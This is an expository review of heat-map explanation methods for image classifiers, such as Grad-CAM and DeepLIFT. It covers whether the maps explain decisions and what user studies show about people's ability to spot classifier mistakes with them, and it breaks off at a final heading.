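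A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The outlines in that collection cover 709 pixels on average, which is less than one cell of a 7 by 7 grid on images of this size. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may be relying on something outside the outlines. That is possible, but Grad-CAM could hardly have scored well here even if the models had relied only on the outlined areas.

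Cedro and Chlebus's second measure averages the share of positive credit that falls inside the outline and the share of negative credit that falls outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative credit, so it can score at most 0.5. A map with the same colour everywhere would score half the outline's share of the image, which makes its score about 0.15 for pets. Grad-CAM's scores on pets range from 0.155 to 0.225, so the lowest is hardly better than a uniform map's. Cedro and Chlebus count these scores as clearly better than the baseline because they give Grad-CAM's baseline as 0.

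### What overlap with an outline measures

Cedro and Chlebus define explanation quality as agreement with an outline, and acknowledge that this is narrower than usefulness to people. It also differs from faithfulness, an objection that Petsiuk and colleagues raised about the hottest-point test. A program that coloured in the most prominent object would score highly for every classifier, even one with random weights. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore say that agreement with people supports only a map's plausibility.

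When an object stands out from its surroundings, a high score is especially weak evidence that the map depends on what the classifier has learned, because edges and brightness alone may be enough to make the map highlight the object. Clark and colleagues make this point about brain lesions, which often look different from the surrounding tissue. They want benchmarks whose important features blend into the background.

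In the scaling study, the model with the highest Grad-CAM overlap on the COVID-19 X-rays also had the lowest classification score of the 11 models tested. This model, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on other chest X-rays, had an overlap of 0.349, and its training had not converged within the 100 passes allowed. Its Grad-CAM maps may have been well placed because it relied on the infected areas or because its earlier training had taught it to respond to lungs in general, and the overlap score would be the same in either case.

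Overlap tests a map's faithfulness when the experimenter knows which area the classifier has to use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues' experiment is in effect such a test, because the random labels forced the networks to use the marked area. A network classifying an ordinary photograph of a pet doesn't have to use the whole animal, so a faithful map may miss much of the outline.

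## Whether showing where amounts to explaining why

A heat map can be sharp, stable and faithful to the classifier and still leave a user unsure why the classifier gave its answer. Suppose the heat map for an image of a robin highlights exactly the bird's breast. The classifier may have used the breast's colour, its rounded outline or the texture of its feathers, and the map could look the same in each case.

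### The argument against maps as explanations

The argument that heat maps do not explain decisions has three premises:

1. An explanation has to say which property of the input the model used.
2. A heat map gives only places and amounts.
3. One place in an image has many properties, such as colour, shape and texture.

If all three are true, no heat map explains a decision, however fine its resolution.

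Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that knowing where a network is looking does not tell a user what it is doing with that part of the image. Her example is a photograph of a dog with two maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they can't explain why the picture should contain a dog rather than a musical instrument. Rudin also criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct class. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably find it sensible, but maps that follow the edges in a photograph can look sensible for every class, even if the classifier is always wrong.

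A map can fail to explain a prediction even when it differs from the maps for other classes, though the problem is easier to see when the maps are duplicates. Grad-CAM gave different maps for the cat and the dog in the same photograph, but Selvaraju and colleagues say the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. A Finer-CAM map, which contrasts two similar classes, can highlight a bird's wing without showing that the wing's colour determined the prediction.

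Even a map that is exact to a single pixel may not show which property of that pixel the classifier used. For example, suppose one simple classifier measures redness and another measures brightness. Both receive a reddish pixel with values of 0.8 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.2 for blue, and the reference is black.

| | Redness classifier | Brightness classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Output | red | ⅔ · (red + green + blue) |
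| DeepLIFT scores for red, green and blue | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.53, 0.13, 0.13 |
| Sum drawn on the map | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output if the pixel turns grey (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The two maps are identical and both are correct, but turning the pixel grey halves one classifier's output and leaves the other's unchanged. The three separate colour scores would have distinguished the classifiers here, but the software added them up. Separate scores would not help with shape or texture, which depend on many pixels together.

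#### Big noses and pointy noses

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, found the same problem in trained classifiers. Their networks predict 40 attributes of celebrity faces and differ only in the weights of their last layer. For one face, they drew maps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. All the maps highlighted the nose, and none showed which of the two attributes it explained. Grad-CAM would probably not separate them either, since a nose fills only a few cells of its grid.

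Cohen and colleagues altered the faces to find out what the classifiers used. To keep the faces realistic, they used an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and redraws it from them. They adjusted the numbers to lower the output for "pointy nose", usually by 0.6, then redrew the face and ran the other classifiers on it. In one set of test images, the output for "big nose" rose by an average of 0.86 for every 1.0 that "pointy nose" fell. The two classifiers therefore respond to largely opposite properties of the same region of the face.

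They also built a classifier with a known fault by adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling". When they altered a face to lower this combined output, the eyebrows changed too. A heat map alone might have caught this fault, because eyebrows and mouths are in different places.

Altered images have their own limits. The autoencoder can reveal only features it can draw, which is why Cohen and colleagues had trouble with birds. Several features may also change at once, so the user still has to work out which mattered.

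### Questions about place alone

The first premise is too strong, because some useful questions are only about which part of an image a network used. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about photographs. One version of the network correctly answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but the map showed that it had relied on the surroundings instead of the ball. A user who wants to know whether the network relied on the ball doesn't need to know which property of the surroundings it used.

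*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a similar case in medicine, where heat maps in a review of models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays showed that many of the models used areas outside the lungs. One such area was the marker that identifies an X-ray taken with a portable machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for sicker patients, so the marker helps predict a bad outcome without showing anything about the lungs. The paper concludes that heat maps are better at revealing that a model relies on the wrong area than at explaining its decisions.

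Rudin partly agrees, accepting that maps can show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out. She also says that even an explanation added to a black box would have revealed that one network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-rays.

Location alone is more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If a faithful map highlights the marker, something is wrong, whatever property the network used there. If it highlights the lungs, the network may have detected signs of disease, or it may have responded to the contrast settings of a particular hospital's machine, which also affect how the lungs appear in the image.

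Location can also identify the property when each candidate property is in a different place. Selvaraju and colleagues asked their question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red base and a yellow cap. The Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" highlighted the base, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The third premise poses little problem here, because the question limits the possible properties to colours and each colour appears in a different place.

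A Grad-CAM map can locate an object correctly without explaining the network's decision. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made an invisible change to the photograph of the cat and dog that caused VGG-16 to answer "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals, although the network now gave both classes almost no probability. The researchers count this as robustness, and it is useful for locating animals, but it does not explain why the network answered "airliner".

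### Doctors and nurses

The Grad-CAM paper's best example of a useful map comes from a classifier that had learned a gender stereotype. Selvaraju and colleagues took the top 250 images for "doctor" and for "nurse" from an image search engine and trained VGG-16 to tell the two apart. The model did well on other images from the same search engine, but its accuracy on the final test was only 82%.

A network trained to tell doctors from nurses labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Grad-CAM maps for the network highlighted people's faces and hairstyles. In the search results used for training, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set, and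 in their examples the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The map supplied only part of this diagnosis. It highlighted the face and hair, which can indicate gender but also age, or show glasses or a surgical cap. The researchers identified gender as the cue by checking which people the network had misclassified and counting the men and women in the training images. Neither step required a heat map, and they could have simply compared the error rates for men and women. The map probably gave them a reason to make that comparison.

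The shortcut of calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for (78 + 93) / 2 = 85.5% of the search images, but for only half of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the test set was close to that balance, a score of 82% means that the network also used other evidence. The maps do not show how much each kind of evidence mattered across the whole test set.

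The retraining is better evidence than the maps, because it changed the suspected cause and the errors fell from 18% to 10%. It is not conclusive, since the new images also brought new faces, clothes and backgrounds. A control model retrained with the same number of new images but the old gender balance would have separated the effect of the balance from the effect of adding new images.

The second set of maps needs as much interpretation as the first. Selvaraju and colleagues say that the retrained network looks at the right regions, but short sleeves are not obviously a better reason than a hairstyle to call someone a nurse. Readers may also stop investigating too early when a map matches what they hope to see. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) warns that maps may lead people to give less weight to important features that the maps don't highlight.

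### DNA, where each position is a letter

The second premise, that a map gives only places and amounts, fails for DNA. A network usually receives a DNA sequence as four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. A DeepLIFT score therefore belongs to a particular letter. For example, it might show that the G at position 57 contributed 0.4 to the output. The reader does not have to choose between colour and texture, because the letter is all that the network receives at that position.

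A single letter explains little, however, because motifs are several letters long, and the same motif can appear at different positions and with slightly different letters. Shrikumar and colleagues knew the motifs in the simulated DNA they used to test DeepLIFT because they had inserted them, but researchers working with real DNA have to find them.

#### From scores to motifs

Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that does this by comparing high-scoring stretches from many sequences. It works in four steps:

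1. Add up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence, and keep the windows whose totals stand out from noise. The noise level comes from shuffled sequences or from a curve fitted to the low scores. By default, between 3% and 20% of windows pass.
2. Take the strongest window in a sequence, widen it on both sides, discard other windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeat. The resulting stretches are called seqlets.
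3. If the network makes several predictions, separate the seqlets according to which predictions they raise or lower.
4. Measure how similar the seqlets are to each other, group the similar ones and combine each group into a motif.

The comparison works better if it also includes letters that are not in the sequence. DeepLIFT's multipliers give a rough estimate of what another letter would have contributed at the same position:

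C(hypothetical letter) ≈ (hypothetical value − reference value) · multiplier

Suppose the reference is zero, the sequence has a C at some position, and the multipliers for A, C, G and T are 2, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. The C scores 0.1, but an A would have scored about 2, so an A there seems to raise the network's output the most. Two seqlets with different letters at that position can therefore still count as examples of the same motif. The estimate for A assumes that the multipliers would stay the same after the change, but in a network with ReLUs they may not.

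The choice of similarity measure matters too. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores −1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1 with two other lists. The first has a 4 in the middle and zeros elsewhere, so it matches the original at one position. The second has a zero in the middle and matches at the other six. Ordinary correlation is higher for the first list (0.98 versus 0.87) because one large score dominates the calculation. They therefore use a version of Jaccard similarity, which divides what two lists have in common by their combined size. It is 4/11 for the first list and 7/11 for the second.

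#### What the motifs explain

*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) applied a newer version of the program to experimental data. The researchers computed DeepLIFT scores, averaged over several references, for every sequence with a positive label. They let the program group up to 10,000 seqlets and compared the resulting motifs with JASPAR, a database of known human motifs. When a motif matches, researchers can interpret a row of high scores as "the network responds to the binding pattern of this protein", which is much closer to an explanation than a highlighted area.

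The last part of that statement comes from the database. The researchers counted a motif as relevant only if published work supported it, so discovering an undescribed motif could earn no credit in their benchmark. A list of motifs also leaves out how the network combines them. Either of two motifs might be enough for the prediction, or the network might need both at a certain distance apart.

Seqlets are easy to compare because DNA has only four letters and the motifs recur in almost the same form. Photographs lack most of these advantages. A pixel's colour is also a kind of content, but no database lists what a row of brown pixels means, and the same ear looks different in every photograph.

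### Looking for patterns across many maps

Patterns that repeat across maps can still help with photographs, even if nobody can read a map like a string of letters. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed maps for many images of the same class, shrank them to a common size and used a clustering program to group similar ones. A person then only has to look at a few examples from each group.

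One study used LRP maps to examine an older type of image classifier that was not a neural network. One group of the maps for "horse" highlighted a bottom corner of the photograph, where many of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright notice. Pasting the notice onto a picture of a car made the classifier label it "horse".

One odd map could be an accident or a fault of the method, but a group of maps with the same odd highlight is worth investigating. Clustering narrows where to look, but a person still has to read the notice and test its effect. Clustering should work best for shortcuts that stay in one place, like a notice or an X-ray marker. Maps highlighting the faces that the doctor-and-nurse classifier used might also form a group, but this would show only that faces mattered.

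### Methods that add the missing content

Another approach is to divide a map's credit among the features the network has learned. The table uses invented numbers for the two nose classifiers. Both classifiers use two channels that respond in the same cell, one to a nose's width and the other to its tip.

| | Credit through the width channel | Credit through the tip channel | Total shown on the map |
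|---|---|---|---|
| "Big nose" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| "Pointy nose" | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The ordinary maps are the same, but the credit per channel shows the difference.

*From "Where" to "What"* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents concept relevance propagation. The method passes credit back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but keeps only the part that flows through a chosen channel. Next to the resulting map, it shows image patches from a dataset in which the same channel contributed strongly to the output. If these patches all show wide noses, the user can reasonably guess that the channel responds to wide noses.

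It is still a guess, because the patches may also share something less obvious, like the grass in Zeiler and Fergus's example. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone has 512 channels, so the user also has to decide which to examine. The choice of LRP rule also matters, because some rules lose the information about the class during the backward pass.

*CRAFT*, from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), looks for patterns spread over several channels. It cuts many images of one class into patches, records a late layer's responses to them, and breaks these responses down into a small number of recurring patterns, called concepts. The patches where a concept is strongest illustrate it. The method then varies the amount of each concept to measure its effect on the output, and it can draw a heat map for each one. The user then has fewer things to interpret than 512 channels. However, the method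 needs a collection of images for every class, the user has to choose the number of concepts, and the concepts only approximate the network's responses.

Neither method names the properties that influence a classification. Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, use labelled features to do this. Their test images include handwritten digits whose strokes vary in thickness and brightness. Both properties belong to the same pixels, and Kori and colleagues say that existing methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, cannot separate their effects. GLANCE trains a second model on the classifier's internal features and matches some of these features to the labels. It can then score thickness and brightness separately, and an image generator shows how the digit would look with thicker strokes.

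GLANCE is demanding to use because it needs labels and a generator, and it cannot name features that have no labels. Kori and colleagues used only ten of the forty labelled attributes for a gender classifier trained on faces. A score for "smile" could therefore include the effect of an attribute they left out.

In the GLANCE paper's own test of faithfulness, where higher is better, GLANCE scored 0.97, DeepLIFT 0.92 and Grad-CAM 0.22. The test favours GLANCE because it measures how much information the explanations share with the internal features that GLANCE extracts. DeepLIFT's high score suggests that a method can reflect those features closely without letting a reader tell thickness from brightness.

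An explanation that names a concept can also name one the classifier never used, which a heat map cannot do. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that predicts from race could imitate the first quite well. An explanation based on the second model would then cite race, although the original model never used it. GLANCE also relies on a second model, so a score for "thickness" needs checking against the original classifier. A tester can thicken the strokes of a digit without changing their brightness, run the classifier again and see whether its output changes as the score predicts.

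## What people can do with the maps

Several research teams have tested whether heat maps improve people's scores on tasks. Grad-CAM helped people work out that a classifier was relying on snow and grass to tell huskies from wolves. It helped them much less in judging whether a particular answer from a classifier was right, and they often accepted wrong answers. None of these experiments included DeepLIFT. The closest evidence comes from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which often give scores similar to DeepLIFT's.

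### Naming the class and picking the better network

In the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, drew a map for one kind, and asked 43 online workers which of the two the map showed. The workers answered correctly 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM.

Someone guessing between two objects would be right about half the time, so the Guided Backpropagation maps were no help. This is expected, because those maps look nearly the same for a cat and a dog. Adding Grad-CAM helped, but the workers still got almost four in ten wrong.

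In a second experiment, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The researchers showed them one map from each network, using only photographs that both had classified correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The workers favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues give the same figures for both experiments in the extended version of the paper, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*.

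Most of the preference for VGG-16 thus appeared even with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps carry little information about the class. The workers may have recognised a better network or preferred tidier pictures. Measuring accuracy on test images is a more direct way to find the better of two networks.

People in both experiments saw the sharpened Guided Grad-CAM maps, not the plain coarse ones, so neither experiment tested how well people can read a plain Grad-CAM map.

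### Judging whether an answer is right

Later studies used the plain maps and set a more practical task. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half of them saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

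One group saw nothing else. Each other group also saw one of four aids: a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label, or a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The table shows how often each group judged the label correctly.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
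|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made no real difference to people's performance on either set. The map made without the classifier did about as well, so there is no sign that people benefited from what Grad-CAM shows about the network. The similar photographs improved performance on ImageNet but worsened it on dogs, and Extremal Perturbation also worsened it on dogs.

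The photographs were deliberately chosen to be hard. The network had classified a third of them correctly and a third wrongly, and the last third contained an invisible change that fooled it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. These results were more favorable to the maps. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.79%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.77%. But people who saw the map made without the classifier also beat the rule by several points. On dogs, the rule reached 81.14%, and people did worse than the rule with or without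 heat maps. Only those who saw similar photographs did better, at 82.88%.

Expertise did not seem to help. Of 11 machine-learning researchers who did the ImageNet task, the five shown Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time and the six shown similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, but these groups are far too small to support a firm conclusion.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT. The closest methods they tried were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They dropped all three after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They would probably have dropped scattered DeepLIFT maps for the same reason, although a pilot is weak evidence.

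#### Believing wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other methods in *HIVE*, running 19 experiments with 50 online participants each. They used photographs of birds and ImageNet objects, and hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for a single prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In another, they saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the map for the correct class. They also chose the map for the class they thought the classifier had predicted. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM. In the last three rows, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

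| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction when it was right | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Believed the prediction when it was wrong | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the correct class when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Picked the classifier's own answer when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

People believed wrong predictions about birds almost as often as right ones. If half of the predictions had been wrong, people would have judged only 52.6% of them correctly.

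The last two rows suggest why. When the classifier misidentified a bird, participants using the maps identified its answer about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but did no better than guessing at finding the correct species. The maps contained some information about which species the classifier had chosen, but almost none about whether that choice was correct. This is not necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM. If a classifier mistakes one bird for another because of the bird's wing, a faithful map for the wrong species should highlight the wing, and it may look just as sensible as a map for the right one.

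Kim and colleagues call the tendency to believe explained predictions confirmation bias. Their figures don't measure how much of this bias the maps caused, because no group judged predictions without an explanation. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. Some participants may have been inclined to say yes anyway. The experiment does show that a map was not enough to make participants suspicious.

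Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. They rated their understanding of the method slightly lower after learning their scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for using fine scales to rate vague qualities, because people's opinions of these qualities differ widely. This criticism is aimed mainly at HIVE's tests of methods that compare an image with stored examples. It matters less for Grad-CAM, where the clearest results come from asking people to choose between four maps.

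### Predicting the classifier's next answer

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this by recruiting 1,150 online participants, and got about 240 usable results for each of three tasks.

Each participant studied 15 photographs and the classifier's answers for them, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs. Most groups saw heat maps while learning, but nobody saw one during the tests, so a map could not reveal the answer. One group learned without maps. Another saw maps of eye-catching areas, unrelated to the classifier, in case any coloured map made people pay more attention.

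The three tasks were:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier told apart two plant families that people could not separate by the shape of the leaf. The useful clues were details such as veins and the leaf's edge.
- **Foxes.** ResNet-50 had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, two ImageNet classes that it often confuses.

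The researchers chose the husky and fox examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Recognizing the animal therefore didn't help people predict the classifier's answer.

The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1.10 means the group was right 10% more often than the group without maps. Bold values mark groups that were significantly more accurate than the group without maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image.

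| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the best method on the huskies and wolves. After the last round, people who had learned with it correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had learned without maps. The map made without the classifier didn't help, so the gain came from information about the classifier. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary people can learn something true about a classifier from Grad-CAM.

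On the leaves, the fine-grained maps did slightly better than Grad-CAM, perhaps because veins and edges are too small for its grid. The differences between the methods are tiny, though, and Grad-CAM's 1.10 is almost the same as the 1.11 that passed the significance test. The result is still worth weighing against the pilot in which Nguyen and colleagues dismissed similar maps as too noisy, since people can apparently use a scattered map when the clues are small.

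On the foxes, no method helped. Grad-CAM had the lowest score of all, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

The evidence from the two methods related to DeepLIFT is mixed. Gradient times input never helped significantly. Integrated Gradients helped on the leaves, but its gain on the huskies was not significant.

#### Three possible reasons for the failure on foxes

Colin and colleagues looked for a property of the maps that would explain where the maps helped. They first checked faithfulness, measured by the deletion test, but it did not predict usefulness. If anything, the methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful.

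They then measured the maps' complexity by how well the files compressed. On the huskies, simpler maps were clearly more useful, which favors Grad-CAM. But the maps for the foxes were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity could not explain the failure there.

The third possibility was that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for. This matters more when the maps highlight the ears of two similar foxes than when they highlight backgrounds such as snow and grass, which people can easily tell apart. Colin and colleagues compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were.

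This is the most convincing of the three explanations, and it fits the case of the two nose classifiers. The evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests, because it comes from only three pairs of classes. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the network and its error rate. A better test would keep the network and the task fixed and vary only how similar the classes look.

Maps that show combinations of regions may help people more with this kind of prediction, as in the study of structured attention graphs, but readers still have to work out which property of a region matters.

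### Finding a fault that nobody has named

In the husky task, every photograph had a background, and participants had to learn a rule that applied repeatedly. A developer inspecting a new classifier has a harder job, because the fault may appear in only a few images and nobody has said what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model.

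The participants inspected a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some versions of the classifier were sound, while others relied on a cue that the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants that there might be such cues.

The study tested three explanation methods, none of them Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT. SmoothGrad produced the only heat maps. TCAV measured how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines, and the third method ranked the training images that most influenced an answer. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

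| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty classifier, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know the cue in advance.

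People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the sound classifier 4 and the faulty one 3, so they may have noticed a problem with the faulty one. But the control group's rating of the sound classifier changed by one point with the warning alone, so a one-point difference may not mean much.

The maps may have been more of a problem than the people reading them. In a separate measurement on the dog classifiers, the researchers put a visible tag on the photographs and compared each SmoothGrad map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.76 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that did not. For Integrated Gradients, a method closely related to DeepLIFT, the averages were 0.79 and 0.77. A careful reader of these maps would see the tag highlighted whether or not the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues found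 the same with their watermark on images of cats and dogs.

On hand X-rays used to classify bone age, Integrated Gradients separated the two cases better, with values of 0.67 and 0.46, so the maps sometimes contain the information. But all the heat-map methods did poorly when the cue was a blurred background, which has no distinct mark for a map to highlight.

Developers who suspect that a classifier uses a visible cue can test the suspicion with maps. Adebayo and colleagues advise them to draw maps for the class that the cue would favour, using images that contain the cue. Given the similarity scores, developers should also draw the same maps for a classifier known not to use the cue.

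### Radiologists and medical heat maps

Online workers have little at stake and no specialist knowledge, so the results might differ for professionals. A chest X-ray study by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, accepted for the medical-imaging conference MICCAI 2026, included a small test with two radiologists. According to The New Indian Express, the team examined four vision-language models, which answer in words when given an image and text. It compared the models' heat maps with areas that radiologists had marked.

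Maps from the model MAIRA-2 overlapped more with the marked areas than maps from MedGemma did, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps higher. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may also want to see the area around an abnormality, to judge how far the disease extends. A broader map could then be more useful than a tight one.

If that is right, Grad-CAM maps may be more useful in practice than their low overlap with radiologists' outlines in the earlier chest X-ray benchmark suggests. But two radiologists are too few to establish a general preference, and their high ratings don't show that the maps improve diagnosis. The paper doesn't specify how the team computed the heat maps, so the result isn't evidence for or against Grad-CAM in particular.

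The maps radiologists like may also not be faithful. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested three versions of MedGemma and several other models by covering parts of chest X-rays and recording which parts changed the answer. A map is trustworthy only if the model uses the image and the map highlights the areas that change the answer when covered. No vision-language model in the study met both conditions. The maps also overlapped with the marked areas no better than shifted or random maps did, and no method placed more than 22% of its total inside the radiologists' outlines.

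A doctor could find a broad map sensible because it covers the diseased area and its surroundings, even if the model's answer depends on something else. To find out whether such maps help, researchers would have to measure how often radiologists accept wrong diagnoses with and without the maps.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Studies like these are rare. The Croatian technology site Bug.hr reports in *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* ("Only 0.7% of explainable AI tested on people") that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. They found that 253 mentioned human evaluation and 126, or 0.7%, backed up their claims with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30% to 40%.

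The survey covers every kind of explanation, not only heat maps. A paper that proves a theorem about attributions or fixes a numerical problem may not need human participants. The low figure therefore means that nobody knows whether most explanations work, not that 99% of them fail.

The measures commonly used in place of tests with people are poor guides to how useful a map is. Nguyen and colleagues compared three common measures of how well a map locates the object with how often people judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and there was practically no correlation on dogs. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between such measures and people's confidence in a prediction. The deletion test also performed poorly in the fox, leaf and husky experiments, so a method can rank higher on the standard measures without becoming any more useful.

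### Why the results differ

How much Grad-CAM helped depended a good deal on the task. It helped most when the question could be answered by pointing to a region of the image, as with the snow behind the wolves, and least when two classes differed in some detail within the same region, as with foxes and dog breeds. The same person could benefit from a map on one task and gain nothing from it on another where the classes look alike.

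Poor maps explain only some of the failures. SmoothGrad could hardly reveal a planted tag if it also marked the tag in classifiers that worked properly. But Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-34, where averaging the gradients does no harm, and the maps still didn't help people judge whether the labels were right. They noticed that the heat maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, so such a map can be faithful and still not help people spot the mistake.

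How often the classifier is wrong also affects the results, because a map can change how readily people accept an answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, except those who saw the map made without the classifier. Suppose a map makes people accept more labels of both kinds, as in this invented example:

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
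| Right labels accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if 80% of labels are right | 74% | 79% |
| Correct decisions if a third of labels are right | 60% | 53% |

The same map looks helpful when the classifier is reliable and harmful when it isn't, even though people get worse at catching mistakes in both cases. This may partly explain why heat maps did better on ImageNet photographs in their natural proportions than on the hard selection. It can't be the whole explanation, because the map made without the classifier also did well on the photographs in natural proportions, and its users tended to reject more labels. Experiments should therefore report results for right and wrong predictions separately, as HIVE does.

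The most worrying finding is that people accept wrong labels, since a warning about mistakes is one of the main things users want from an explanation. When dog photographs had been changed invisibly, adding a heat map or similar photographs tended to make people agree with the network's wrong label. Selvaraju and colleagues showed Guided Grad-CAM maps for several of VGG-16's mistakes and remarked that the maps made the mistakes "seem justifiable". Such maps help a developer who already knows the answer is wrong to see how the mistake came about, but they give a user who doesn't know a reason to believe the wrong answer.

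It is still unclear whether people overtrust predictions because of the maps or because they are generally willing to believe a computer. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same predicted labels with a real map, a map made without the classifier, and no map, and counting how many wrong labels they accept in each case.

### The case for a quick, coarse map

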